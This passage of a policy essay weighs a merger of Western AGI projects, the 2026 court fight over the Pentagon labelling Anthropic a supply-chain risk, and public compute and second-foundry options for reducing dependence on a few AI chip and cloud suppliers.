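Hadshar and Davidson had already examined the extreme case, a merger of Western AGI projects into one, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They find the effect on racing unclear, because a merger would end the race between Western companies but might speed up the one with China. They are also unsure about security, because a single project would have fewer openings to defend but would be a more attractive target. They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, since one set of leaders would control the best models with no competitor to compare them with. On balance, they lean against pushing for a merger.

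Belfield sees the same choice differently. He expects frontier training to become so expensive that only the richest companies and states can afford it, which makes megaprojects run by Big Tech or by single nations the realistic alternatives to an allied project. An allied project could be more legitimate, safer and harder to misuse because several governments would have a say. It would begin with a pilot, expand as it produced results, absorb the remaining projects and then seek agreements with adversaries. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also expected the US government to take over. He argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a public chain of command under an old constitution is better suited to control such a technology than a start-up.

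The two sides disagree mostly about how well governments would restrain themselves. If courts, legislatures and allies can constrain the merged project, it has checks that no company has. If they can't, merging removes the check that rival companies provide, and that check would be very hard to restore. This favours waiting, because several projects can merge later but a merged one is difficult to split.

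The safety case for a merger is also weaker than it looks, because a common rule removed most of the risk in Gan's model of the race while leaving three separate developers in place. A merger therefore has to offer more than an end to racing. It could pool compute to extend a lead over China, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each used more compute at the end of 2025 than all Chinese companies together were known to own. The argument for pooling is stronger if the amount of compute smuggled into China was near the top of Epoch AI's estimated range.

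### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic in 2026 is the best available evidence of how a government might put pressure on a developer through its suppliers. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused out of concern about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In February President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the company of endangering national security and designated it a "supply chain risk".

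Losing the department's business cost Anthropic little directly. The cancelled contract was worth an estimated $200 million, a little over two days of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year. The label was a wider threat because, as Hegseth first announced it, it would have forced military contractors to cut ties with the company. Those contractors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply most of the compute behind Claude.

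The courts have split on the designation. In March Judge Rita Lin in California blocked most of it, and in August she ruled against the government. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work. The Pentagon had said that month that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

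Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

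There is no sign that any cloud company cut Anthropic off, and Google and Amazon both committed more money to it after the designation. They had a strong financial reason to keep it as a customer. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, signed in 2022, is worth at most $9 billion until 2028, split between Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Anthropic's minimum payments to the first three average $34 billion a year. But the March injunction removed most of the pressure early, so nobody knows how the cloud companies would have behaved under a full ban. A smaller developer that paid them less would have had much less protection.

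Using three platforms would not have helped Anthropic either, because all three owners are American companies that sell to the US government. Like the shared foundry in the probability example, the government could disrupt all three platforms at once.

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, had the opposite fear about private power. He accepted that the department could reasonably worry that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not do tasks the contract allowed. A general does not want a supplier to be able to change a weapon after selling it. Yet the limits Anthropic asked for resemble the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues want in military contracts.

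The Pentagon could drop Claude because it could turn to Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Having several developers meant that no single company held a veto over the armed forces, but also that Anthropic's refusal did not stop much. OpenAI signed a deal without the limits Anthropic had sought. With only one developer, either the company or the government would have had to give way, and the government also enforces court rulings, issues export licences and could take control of the company if it chose.

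### Public compute and second suppliers

Governments could reduce dependence on a few companies by buying chips themselves and lending them to universities, start-ups and safety researchers. Existing plans are small by frontier standards. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy the whole machine for almost a year. In 2023 an American task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource. Each year's share would cover about four days of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute, which the legislature has yet to fund.

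The European Union has been more ambitious, announcing in 2025 a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip equalled 2.5 H100e, the five would hold 1.25 million H100e, about as much as Anthropic used at the end of 2025. That would be 3 per cent of the world's compute in mid-2026, and the share will fall by the time the gigafactories open.

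Public compute on this scale can't create a rival to Google, but it could let outside researchers test models and study their failures without asking a cloud company for credits. That work needs hundreds or thousands of chips, not millions. Public compute would not protect anyone from a halt at TSMC, because its machines use the same TSMC-made chips. It also lets officials choose who gets compute, so after the Pentagon dispute, an independent body that allocates time by published rules would be worth having.

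A second foundry would do more for resilience but is harder to get. Tesla's contract with Samsung is a rare example of a large AI chip order placed outside TSMC. TSMC has promised to spend $165 billion in Arizona, including on packaging, which would reduce dependence on Taiwan but not on TSMC. A separate supply chain can also be inefficient, as in China. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei planned 600,000 of its Ascend 910C accelerators for 2026, made by the Chinese foundry SMIC, but that only about 20 per cent of the chips came out usable.

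Designers can't send the same layout to another foundry, because each foundry has its own manufacturing process. Suppose adapting a design for a second foundry costs $500 million. Spread over a million chips, that is $500 each, or 2 per cent of the $25,000 that Anthropic reportedly agreed to pay for an Ironwood. Over 100,000 chips, it is $5,000 each, or 20 per cent. Google and Nvidia could easily afford a second design, though neither has much reason to pay for one while TSMC's factories keep running. For a newcomer, it could cost more than the custom chip was meant to save.
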